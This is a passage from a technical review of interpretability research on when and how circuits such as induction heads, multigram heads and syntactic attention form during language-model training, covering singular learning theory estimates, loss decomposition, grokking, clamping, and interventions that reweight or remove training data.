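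This affects the dates of most task circuits, which depend on when the model began to give the right answer. He and colleagues say it also affects the head scores that Tigges and colleagues computed from the logits. To test whether the unembedding determines the delay, they trained models with 31 million parameters that differed in how fast this matrix learned. Faster learning closed the gap sooner and hardly changed the final loss. They trained each model only once, but the result suggests that a circuit's date in the first few billion tokens may partly reflect when the unembedding was learned.

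Bayazit and colleagues leave the task of linking features into circuits for future work. It would require crosscoders on many layers and a way to trace which components connect the features. A crosscoder needs more compute as the number of checkpoints grows, so a study of more layers would probably have to use fewer checkpoints.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory starts from the weights instead of the activity. Many settings of a network's weights compute almost the same function, and the theory measures how much freedom the weights have around a given setting $w^*$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher than at $w^*$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does this volume:

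$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, while $c$ and $m$ are constants that matter less. If the loss rises quadratically in all $d$ directions, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. A direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing, and one in which the loss rises with the fourth power adds 1/4 instead of 1/2. For example, if the loss is $(u+v)^2$, only the sum of the two weights matters, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 rather than 1. A low coefficient means the weights can vary in many ways with little effect on the loss, and researchers often interpret it as a sign that the model is doing something simple.

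Nobody can compute this volume for a language model. Researchers estimate $\lambda$ by letting the weights wander near $w^*$ in small, noisy steps that favour low loss, and measuring how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, $\beta$ controls how strongly the steps push the weights toward low loss, and another setting controls how far the weights can move from $w^*$. The theory assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum of the loss, but a mid-training checkpoint usually is not.

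### Five stages in a small model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout a 50,000-step training run of a model with 3 million parameters, two attention layers and no MLP blocks. They used plateaus in the curve as the boundaries between stages and only then looked for what the model had learned in each.

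| Stage | Steps | Share of training | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | 0–2% | Predictions came to match word-pair statistics |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | 2–13% | The model learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | 13–17% | Previous-token heads formed |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | 17–34% | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
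| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | 34–100% | Nothing that the researchers could identify |

The order fits what other studies found in larger models, and similar stages appeared in runs with other seeds. The method needed no prior definition of an induction head to place a boundary where these heads began to form, but explaining the boundary did require one. The match is weaker for stages 2 and 3, because some first-layer heads had already begun to attend more to the previous token in stage 2. The coefficient fell during stage 3, so the model apparently became simpler while part of a circuit was forming. Hoogland and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear.

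They also expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to show up in a coefficient for the whole model.

### The multigram circuit

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) looked for smaller changes in the same 3-million-parameter model. They let one head's weights vary at a time and held the rest of the model fixed, which gave each of the 16 heads its own coefficient.

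The heads' curves were similar at first and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types the researchers had assigned by other means: previous-token heads, a current-token head, induction heads and "multigram" heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many multigrams ended with higher coefficients than heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction.

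The discovery of a new circuit came from a second refinement, which changes the text on which the loss is measured. The steps were as follows:

1. The researchers took a model with only one layer, which can learn only simple multigrams, and used its predictions as the text distribution. A head's coefficient on this distribution reflects how much it holds about simple multigrams.
2. From stage 3 on, this coefficient fell sharply in the multigram heads of the first layer. That was surprising, because ablation showed that these heads still mattered mainly for multigrams.
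3. They guessed that the first-layer heads were giving up simple multigrams in order to help the second layer with harder ones.
4. They tested this on brackets. Head 5 in the second layer helps the model close brackets. Near the end of training, cutting off what the first-layer multigram heads send to this head raised the loss on nested brackets, but made little difference on simple ones.
5. Scores computed from the weights showed that the second-layer multigram heads read more and more of what the first-layer ones write, starting in stage 4.

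The coefficients in the first two steps only showed where to look. The evidence that the heads work together came from path patching and the weight scores, and the patching covered only one second-layer head and one kind of pattern. This is good evidence for a circuit that closes nested brackets, but weaker evidence for one that handles complex multigrams in general. Nobody had been looking for this circuit. The clue was the shape of a curve over training, and the coefficients at the final checkpoint alone would not have revealed it.

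Wang, Hoogland and colleagues warn that they cannot guarantee the values of their coefficient estimates, but they trust the ranking. A head with a higher estimate probably has a higher coefficient.

### Susceptibilities and the spaces

A related method asks which predictions each head is involved in. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025), the weights again vary slightly around their trained values. The susceptibility of a component $C$ to the next token $y$ in context $x$ is

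$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big)$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in the overall loss when only $C$ varies, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this one token and $L$ is the average loss. If changes to a head that hurt the model overall also make $y$ less likely, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head promotes $y$. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses it.

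Each token in context then has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head in the same small model. Wang, Baker and colleagues projected these lists onto a plot where similar tokens lie close together, and compared the plot at four checkpoints. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, tokens that complete a repeated sequence separated from the rest, as expected when the induction circuit forms.

The picture also contained something new, a group of space and newline tokens that had split off from the main body by step 9,000. These tokens followed other spaces, and those further out in the group had more spaces before them. The researchers call this group the "spacing fin" and think the model developed a structure for counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads.

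The fin is a group of tokens, not of model components, and nobody has shown which heads, if any, count the spaces. Long runs of spaces occur mostly in code and tables, so the heads might be responding to the type of document instead. One could test this by adding spaces to ordinary prose, or by removing heads and checking whether the model loses track of the number of spaces. The tokeniser also matters, because it often treats a space as its own token. Wang, Baker and colleagues describe most of this as unfinished work. The overall picture was much the same in four runs with different seeds, although the heads involved differed.

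### Does the theory work on larger models?

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) has since used susceptibilities to report responses in Pythia 14M to hundreds of patterns, from sentence openings to conventions of code and mathematics, with structure that persists across model sizes. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that the largest models studied so far are Pythia 6.9B and a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They note that the estimates at this scale covered either whole models or components whose function nobody had established independently. Nobody could therefore tell whether a change in the coefficient marked the formation of a circuit.

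Ji and colleagues ran such a check on Pythia 1B. They first used interventions to identify a five-stage circuit that closes nested brackets, then measured the loss around all 144 heads and MLP blocks at all 154 checkpoints. The model learned this task gradually and only partly. At the end of training, it gave the correct closing bracket in 60% of cases, though most of its errors were opening brackets, which are also allowed at most of these positions.

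They found that, with the usual settings, the estimator moves each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions, so the result is little use for describing the checkpoint. Settings tight enough to preserve the predictions make the estimate almost independent of the data. Ji and colleagues therefore kept the weights within a region where the predictions stay the same, and there much of the estimate came from ordinary curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises in each direction.

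The second problem is what the curvature tracks. Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in how much the bracket task depended on it (median rank correlation 0.51), but most of this correlation came from a trend that all the components shared. The number of tightly constrained directions was more specific to single components. It followed causal change across the model as a whole, but not the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

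Independent tests confirmed the stages and the multigram circuit in the small model, so the result does not overturn that work. Hoogland and colleagues had also compared the coefficient with curvature in a small transformer for linear regression, and found that only the coefficient gave clear stage boundaries. But in models of a billion parameters, a change in the coefficient is not yet a reliable sign that a particular circuit has formed.

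### Splitting the loss

Average training loss can hide sudden improvements on a few tokens. The loss on a single token can also hide a change if predicting that token depends on several skills that the model learns at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore split the loss both by example and by direction in weight space.

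Between two checkpoints, the weights move from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. The change in the loss on example $x$ is approximately a sum over directions $b$:

$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is how steeply this example's loss changes in direction $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved in that direction. The full method, POLCA, adds a correction for curvature. It uses directions in which the loss curves most strongly at various points in training. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues add up the changes over time and group examples whose running totals follow similar curves.

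The researchers first tested POLCA on a model with 9 million parameters that learns to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1, and they wanted to see whether POLCA would find this skill without their specifying it in advance. Grouping by the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries, which made up at most 51% of any group. In the best POLCA group, carries made up 97%.

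That comparison somewhat favors POLCA, because it produces a new set of groups for each direction and so has many more chances to produce one pure group. A fairer baseline would shuffle the labels and report the best group that appears by chance. A more convincing result is that one of the two most important directions already produced a group with 90% carries.

They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its curve dropped suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens declined smoothly.

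POLCA identifies examples and directions, but not components. A direction involves all the weights at once, so researchers would still have to find out which heads or neurons changed. The method also needs frequent checkpoints. The arithmetic study measured the loss every 20 steps, while Pythia's checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart. Calculating the directions for large models takes a lot of compute.

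### Are these phase transitions?

In physics, a phase transition is a change, such as water boiling, that becomes perfectly sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* adopted the working hypothesis that networks acquire their structure through transitions of this kind. Singular learning theory gives the hypothesis a precise form for Bayesian statistics, which considers all settings of the weights at once and favours those that fit the data. How much it favours a region around a minimum $w^*$ depends on the region's free energy, where lower is better:

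$$F_n \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

Suppose that region 1 is simple and region 2 fits better but is more complex. Region 2 has the lower free energy once

$$n\,(\ell_1 - \ell_2) > (\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\log n$$

The left side grows faster than the right, so with enough data the preference switches suddenly from region 1 to region 2. As it does, the loss falls and the coefficient rises.

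The obvious objection is that the evidence from real training runs consists mostly of S-shaped curves, which have many causes. A circuit with two parts will often produce one. Each part is useful only to the extent that the other exists, so both grow slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when there is little left to gain. If $a$ is the strength of the circuit and $r$ a constant rate, a simple model of this is

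$$\frac{da}{dt} = r\,a\,(1-a)$$

The solution is an S-curve that takes about $4.4/r$ to rise from 10% to 90%. Nothing switches at any point.

Proponents can reply that the hypothesis is about whether the model moves to a region with a different coefficient, which one can measure separately, and not about the shape of the curve. Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier work on small autoencoders in which ordinary training and Bayesian inference both went through rapid transitions, with sudden changes in the coefficient. Kangaslahti and colleagues, who treat "phase transition" as a colloquial term, reply instead that many sudden changes at different times add up to a smooth curve, so a smooth curve is not evidence against sudden changes.

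The first reply is sound in principle, but it depends on a link between the formula and training that Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge is not understood in general. The formula describes how a distribution over all weights changes as the amount of data grows, whereas training follows a single path through the weights. Hoogland and colleagues also expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, which makes the hypothesis harder to test because both a jump and a slow rise would fit it.

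The second reply shows that hidden jumps are possible, but not that they are common. Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 36% of their arithmetic groups had a "hidden breakthrough", compared with none for the ordinary loss. However, they count a breakthrough whenever a curve's sharpest bend comes after step 1,000. Even a very gradual curve has a sharpest bend, so the figure counts late changes without measuring how abrupt they were.

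Ge and colleagues asked whether single features appear abruptly enough to be the units of phase changes, and found both abrupt and gradual ones. Even for the induction circuit, how abruptly it seems to form depends on the measure. In the 3-million-parameter model, the attention scores of the induction heads rose mostly in stage 4, but the connection between them and the previous-token heads, measured from the weights, had been growing since about step 2,000.

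A stronger test would be to use the coefficient to predict that a circuit is about to form, which should be possible if the coefficient tracks something that governs training. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has done this, and that the matches between changes in the coefficient and known events were all made after training had finished.

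## Experiments that train models to watch or shift formation

Nearly all the dates so far come from checkpoints of ordinary training runs. If two things appear at the same checkpoint, one may have caused the other, or both may follow from something else, such as the model's general progress. Ablation can show that the model depends on a component at that checkpoint, but not that the model needed the component to learn. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that removing a component can harm the model even after the component has stopped being useful, because other parts of the network have adapted to it.

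A better test is to change one thing during training and see what else changes. Olsson and colleagues did this with their smeared-key models. Such tests require training new models, often dozens, so almost all of them use small ones. With a small model, researchers can also choose a task so simple that they can work out the whole circuit and then measure its growth.

### A circuit that grows out of sight

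In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The model adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so the answer to 100 + 50 is 37. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and each epoch was one pass through it. The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This late jump is an example of grokking.

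The finished model does addition by rotating around a circle:

1. The embedding turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. In the main model, $k$ takes five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If $x$ and $y$ are the angles of the two numbers, the rule for the cosine is

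$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y$$

3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of each possible answer $c$ and add up the results:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. Take 100 + 50 with $k = 14$. The number 100 lies at 140° and 50 lies at 70°, which adds up to 210°, and 37 also lies at 210°. But 29 lies at 213°, so this frequency alone can hardly tell the two answers apart. The other frequencies can:

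| $k$ | Cosine for 37 | Cosine for 29 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total, if all weights $\alpha_k$ are 1 | 5 | 1.40 |

The formula explains 95% of the variance in the model's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, so they could measure its growth in two ways. The restricted loss is computed with only the five frequencies left in the logits, and it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. It is low while the model relies on memorised answers and rises as the model comes to depend on the circuit.

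| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell; restricted loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall; training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss dropped suddenly, restricted loss kept falling and the weights shrank sharply |

The circuit therefore grew for about 8,000 epochs without affecting test performance, probably because the memorised part of the model still produced large, arbitrary outputs on pairs it had not seen. Weight decay favours the circuit, which does the task with smaller weights, and eventually removes the memorised part. Models trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation did not grok. But the restricted loss continued to fall during cleanup, so the circuit wasn't quite finished when the jump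 began.

The experiment shows that a circuit can form gradually and still produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Any study that dates a circuit by its behaviour could therefore date it too late, though the error would probably be smaller in a language model. The long delay before behaviour changes requires a training set small enough to memorise. When the researchers gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, and both fell sharply together. Little of Pythia's training text is repeated, so most of what the models predict during training is new to them.

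The two measures also depend on frequencies that the researchers found in the finished model. If the network had first used other frequencies and then dropped them, the restricted loss would not have shown this. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the measures cannot predict when the jump will come.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers can easily overlook a simple circuit. Networks also grok modular multiplication, but their weights look like a dense mixture of ordinary frequencies. The networks turn multiplication into addition by representing each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$,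 which is 5. The embedding is sparse when measured in frequencies of the exponents. A restricted loss based on ordinary frequencies would have shown no circuit forming.

### Supplying parts of the induction circuit

An induction circuit has several parts, and a checkpoint study measures only their combined growth. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) measured how fast each part forms when the others are already in place. They used a method they call clamping, which forces chosen activations at every training step to the values a working circuit would produce, while the rest of the network learns as usual.

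Their models have two attention layers and no MLP blocks, and are trained on synthetic sequences. Each sequence shows an image of a handwritten character and its label, then a second character and its label, then one of the two characters again, and the model has to give that character's label. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorise them and has to get the answer from earlier in the sequence.

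At first the models only learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy. The loss stayed level for a while, then dropped to nearly zero as induction heads formed.

A simplified version of the researchers' toy model shows how clamping can reveal parts that depend on each other. The circuit has three parts with strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and works only to the extent that all three do:

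$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

If all three start at 0.1, $a$ initially grows at a rate of about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, $a$ initially grows at 0.9, ninety times as fast, and approaches its final value smoothly, with no plateau. A smooth curve under clamping therefore suggests only one part is left to learn.

Singh and colleagues applied this reasoning to a network with a single active head in the second layer:

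| Parts supplied from the start | Parts left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | All the rest | Much the same shape |
| The whole first-layer part | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First-layer part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
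| First-layer part and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| First-layer part and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

They conclude that the abrupt change comes from three interacting subcircuits. The first-layer subcircuit attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the matching one finds the earlier occurrence of the current character, and the copying one sends the label to the output. Researchers had often assumed copying was easy and concentrated on matching.

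Each part formed much faster alone than the whole circuit did, so most of the delay came from the parts' dependence on each other. Which part slowed the circuit depended on the data. Matching took longer to learn when there were more kinds of character, and copying took much longer when there were more labels. Neither change slowed the other part, but both delayed the full circuit, and the ordinary loss curve could not have shown why.

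The same study also shows why ablating a single head can mislead. Several second-layer heads became induction heads. The strongest one reached 98% accuracy on its own, but removing it lowered the network's accuracy by only about 1% because the others could make up for it. When the researchers trained networks with only one second-layer head active, every head eventually learned the task, but later than the full network did. Extra heads can therefore speed up learning even if the finished model hardly needs them.

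The number of iterations doesn't apply to language models, and the interaction may be weaker there too. In the synthetic task, a first-layer part has no obvious use until the other two exist. In ordinary text, attending to the previous token also helps with other things, such as predicting common three-word phrases, so a language model may already have that part when it begins to learn induction. The copying part may be harder to learn in a language model because there are tens of thousands of possible outputs instead of five. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads, but they have not tested this on text.

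### Induction reduced to three numbers

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a similar task mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their simplified transformer has two layers with one head each, and each layer's output goes into a separate part of the vector. They prove that if all weights start at zero and each update uses the whole data distribution, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is.

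In experiments, only three of these 19 numbers grew large, and they correspond closely to the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found. $\alpha$ makes the first layer attend from each label to the item before it, $\beta$ makes the second layer match the query with an earlier item, and $\gamma$ sends what the second layer retrieves to the output. Training only these three gave almost the same curves, slightly faster.

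For this three-number version, the researchers prove that the parts always form in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. If the sequence contains $N$ pairs of items and labels, the times grow as

$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2)$$

The symbol $\Theta(N^2)$ means that for long sequences the time is roughly proportional to $N^2$, so twice as many pairs take about four times as long. The explanation follows the signal through the model:

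- An untrained attention layer returns the average of everything it can see. This average contains a little of the right label, about $1/N$ of it, which is enough for the model to start learning to output labels.
- Once the output works, the second layer benefits from attending to the right label. It can begin to match because the untrained first layer already carries a faint trace of each item to its label. The trace also weakens with $N$, which makes this step slower.
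- Once matching works, a sharper first layer helps a great deal, and attention to the previous item forms quickly.

The part that resembles a previous-token head forms last here, although the finished circuit uses it first. A circuit's parts therefore don't necessarily form in the order it uses them.

This order probably doesn't hold for language models. In the 3-million-parameter model that Hoogland and colleagues trained on ordinary text, previous-token heads formed before induction heads. Muşat and colleagues' proof also assumes that all items are equally dissimilar and that the query always refers to the last pair. The dependence on length is more likely to hold in some form, but a language model can learn from a word that recurs ten tokens later, so the distance between repeated words may matter more than the full context length.

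### Discouraging attention to grammar

The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to ordinary language modelling. They trained BERT, a model that predicts hidden words using the text on both sides. Some heads in BERT come to attend from a word to a grammatically linked one, such as from a verb to its object. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they pick the best head for each grammatical relation and count how often the word that head attends to most is the right one.

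In ordinary training, this score rose abruptly during a steep drop in the loss that spanned 20,000–30,000 steps, or 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. A little later, still within the drop, the model began to improve on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one. The order suggests that the heads made the grammatical ability possible. But among models that differed only in random seed, those with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar, which gave the researchers a reason to doubt this explanation.

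They therefore added a term to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{fill-in}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} s(x_i, x_j)$$

The sum runs over all grammatically linked pairs of words, and $s$ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head, added up over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps (about 13 billion tokens), averaged over three seeds. The researchers briefly fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

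| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither the structure nor the grammatical ability showed a clear abrupt rise. The second row is evidence that the penalty did not hurt grammar merely by making the model worse overall, because rewarding syntactic attention increased the loss even more but left the BLiMP score unchanged.

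The claim that this attention is necessary for grammar is still too strong. A score of 0.67 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also discourages attention to the words that matter for grammar, so the experiment may show that a model needs information from those words without showing that it needs specialised heads to get it. A control could penalise attention to equally informative words that have no grammatical link.

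Briefly penalizing syntactic attention made it appear earlier and more strongly once the penalty ended. Longer suppression delayed and weakened it, and after enough suppression it never rose abruptly. The researchers explain this by competition between strategies. Under the penalty, the loss curve bent early, at about 6,000 steps (0.8 billion tokens), which they attribute to an alternative strategy that relies less on grammatical links. The model could still develop syntactic attention if the penalty ended before this bend, but ending the penalty during the bend produced a worse model than ending it at any other time.

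So whether a structure forms can depend on what the model learned earlier, and a delay early in training can become permanent. No checkpoint study could have shown this. The small advantage of brief suppression matters less because it was no longer significant after longer training.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to models such as Pythia. They have access only to the text before the word they predict, so they cannot use half of BERT's grammatical links when they predict it. The score also measures attention patterns, not a complete circuit. Nobody has repeated the experiment on the agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues tracked, where it could test their scaffold hypothesis.

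### Removing and repeating training text

Researchers can change the text instead of the model or the loss. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, using the original settings and order of text. They saved checkpoints much more often than the public runs did, then looked for the text that helped a particular head form.

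To find it, they estimated how the head's score $f$ would change if a training sample $z$ counted slightly more:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta f$$

Here $\theta$ contains only the head's weights, $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, and $H$ is a matrix that describes how the loss curves as these weights change. $H$ is too large to invert directly, so they used an approximation. For an induction head, $f$ measures how much the head raises the logit of the correct token in repeated random sequences. For a previous-token head, $f$ is the head's attention to the preceding token.

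They restricted the search to the period in which each head formed. The frequent checkpoints give more precise dates than the public ones, which have nothing between steps 512 and 1,000. The table shows where each period ends, in billions of tokens:

| Model | Previous-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Pythia 31M | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Pythia 70M | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Pythia 160M | 1.5 | 1.7 |

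The previous-token head formed first in all four models. In three of them the lead was only 100 steps, or 0.2 billion tokens, and each type of head has its own score, so a different passing score could reverse the order. Both types formed earlier in the larger models, a difference that would be hard to see in the public checkpoints.

The researchers then trained the models again, either leaving out the most influential samples or repeating them shortly before or during the rise. These were usually 8–10% of the samples in the period, which is less than 0.1% of the text in a full Pythia run. Leaving them out delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or repeating the same number of random samples made little difference.

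Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX, database entries and strings of meaningless characters. That makes sense because induction heads predict repetitions. But repetition of short sequences didn't fully explain their influence, because a control set with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences had a weaker effect. Artificial text built from patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model also raised the induction score of all four models, by 10–16% at the end of the period.

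### Was there a triggering batch?

The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential samples, which mainly affected when the heads formed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a particular batch of text triggers the abrupt rise, and Chen, Luo and Pan report three further results against it.

The influential samples were spread evenly over the period. If one batch had been the trigger, they should have been concentrated just before the rise. The samples were also interchangeable. In the 14-million-parameter model, the researchers replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400–1,500 with others from up to 400 steps earlier or 500 steps later, which also worked better than random text. The induction score still rose when they excluded a random 95% of the samples, even though doing so would very probably have removed any single trigger.

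They conclude that the circuit builds up steadily and that the rise comes once the model has seen enough text. Singh and colleagues' toy model shows how this could happen. If the parts of a circuit strengthen each other, a constant push from the data produces a long delay and then a fast rise. Nearly all of Olsson and colleagues' models were trained on the same text in the same order, but given these results, the shared order probably doesn't explain why their induction heads formed at similar times.

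The 95% result is weaker evidence for accumulation than against a trigger. If the model only had to see a certain amount of useful text, losing 95% of it should have caused a very long delay. Pythia's training method rescales each update, though, so learning from a twentieth of the batch makes the steps noisier without making them twenty times smaller. The number of updates may therefore matter as well as the amount of text. Training with different batch sizes could separate the two.

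In-context learning changed together with the induction heads, getting worse when the researchers left out the influential samples and better when they repeated them. This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in one run, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the heads, because repetitive text could improve in-context learning in other ways too. The researchers acknowledge that a hidden common cause is still possible.

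The method had less precise effects in the largest of the four models. In Pythia 160M, one induction head lost 0.26 of its score under the intervention while others grew stronger, whereas in Pythia 14M no head's score changed by more than about 0.1. A study of a larger model would have to follow all the heads of a type, since a delay in one may only mean that another has taken its place. Chen, Luo and Pan also searched for influential text in OLMo-2 1B and 7B and found more abstract patterns, such as lists of similar phrases and tables of months and values. They did not retrain these models, so nobody knows whether removing that text would delay anything.

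### Changing the weight of repeated text

Leaving out a small share of the text that helps induction heads form delays them, but leaving out nearly all of it can prevent them. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) retrained the 3-million-parameter model from Hoogland and colleagues. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, mainly ones that continue a repeated sequence, and changed how much these tokens count in the loss. They trained four models for each setting.

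With a weight of zero, induction heads hardly formed. With two or four times the normal weight, they formed earlier and ended up stronger. Models with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with four times the weight often had three.

The result for zero is almost true by definition, since training that doesn't reward predicting repetitions puts little pressure on a model to learn to predict them. The previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, which is more informative. Much of the pressure to form them may come from induction, at least in a two-layer model with no MLP blocks. However, the reweighting was not perfectly selective. The direction Wang and Murfet used to choose tokens contrasts repeated sequences with word endings, so it may also have removed other text that previous-token heads learn from.

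In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet changed which algorithm a model learned. Small transformers had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training examples also allowed a shortcut, checking only whether the string had as many opening as closing brackets. With the original examples, some models learned to check the nesting and most learned to count. After they added strings that were nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, all 100 newly trained models learned to count. Adding strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets led more models to check the nesting.

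According to the theory, the added strings would cause the second shift by raising the local learning coefficient of the counting solution, making it less favoured. Instead, they lowered the coefficient of both solutions, and the nesting solution's fell more. The text chosen using the theory did cause the shift, but not for the predicted reason. The experiment compared only finished models, so it doesn't show when either algorithm formed. It does show that a small change in the training text can replace one circuit with another. A study that looked only for the expected circuit would then report that it never formed.

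## Why so few circuits have been followed

Tigges and colleagues called this kind of work scarce in 2024, but it has since become more common. Between 2023 and early December 2026, researchers published at least 24 studies that tested a type of attention head, a group of neurons or a task circuit at three or more points in a language model's pretraining. This count leaves out induction heads, models trained on artificial tasks, studies that follow only features, and training that starts from a finished model.

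| Year | Studies | Followed for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | A neuron for German text; heads in BERT that link grammatically related words |
| 2024 | 5 | Sink, previous-token and multigram heads; arithmetic; the indirect object, greater-than, pronoun and agreement circuits |
| 2025 | 5 | Function-vector heads; heads that settle the meaning of ambiguous words; bigram subnetworks; recall of facts |
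| 2026 | 12 | Retrieval heads; semantic roles; labels learned from the prompt; nested brackets; multiple-choice questions; Python syntax |

Half of the 24 studies appeared in 2026, though AI research as a whole also grew. Much of the new work covered subjects that researchers had already followed. Six studies cover previous-token heads, three cover sink heads, three cover subject-verb agreement, two cover the indirect object task, and two cover arithmetic. Most of the other subjects have a single study, usually of one model family.

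The true number is probably higher, because some results are in appendices, where they are easy to miss. Li and Subramani report the results for their ten OLMo-2 checkpoints in an appendix. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) also has an appendix that compares, at eight checkpoints, the circuits BLOOM 1.7B uses to conjugate verbs in different languages. On average, these circuits grew more alike during training. Bayazit and colleagues, by contrast, found that Hindi and Arabic came to share fewer of their top agreement features with other languages in BLOOM. Both findings can be true, since two languages can use the same heads to process different features.

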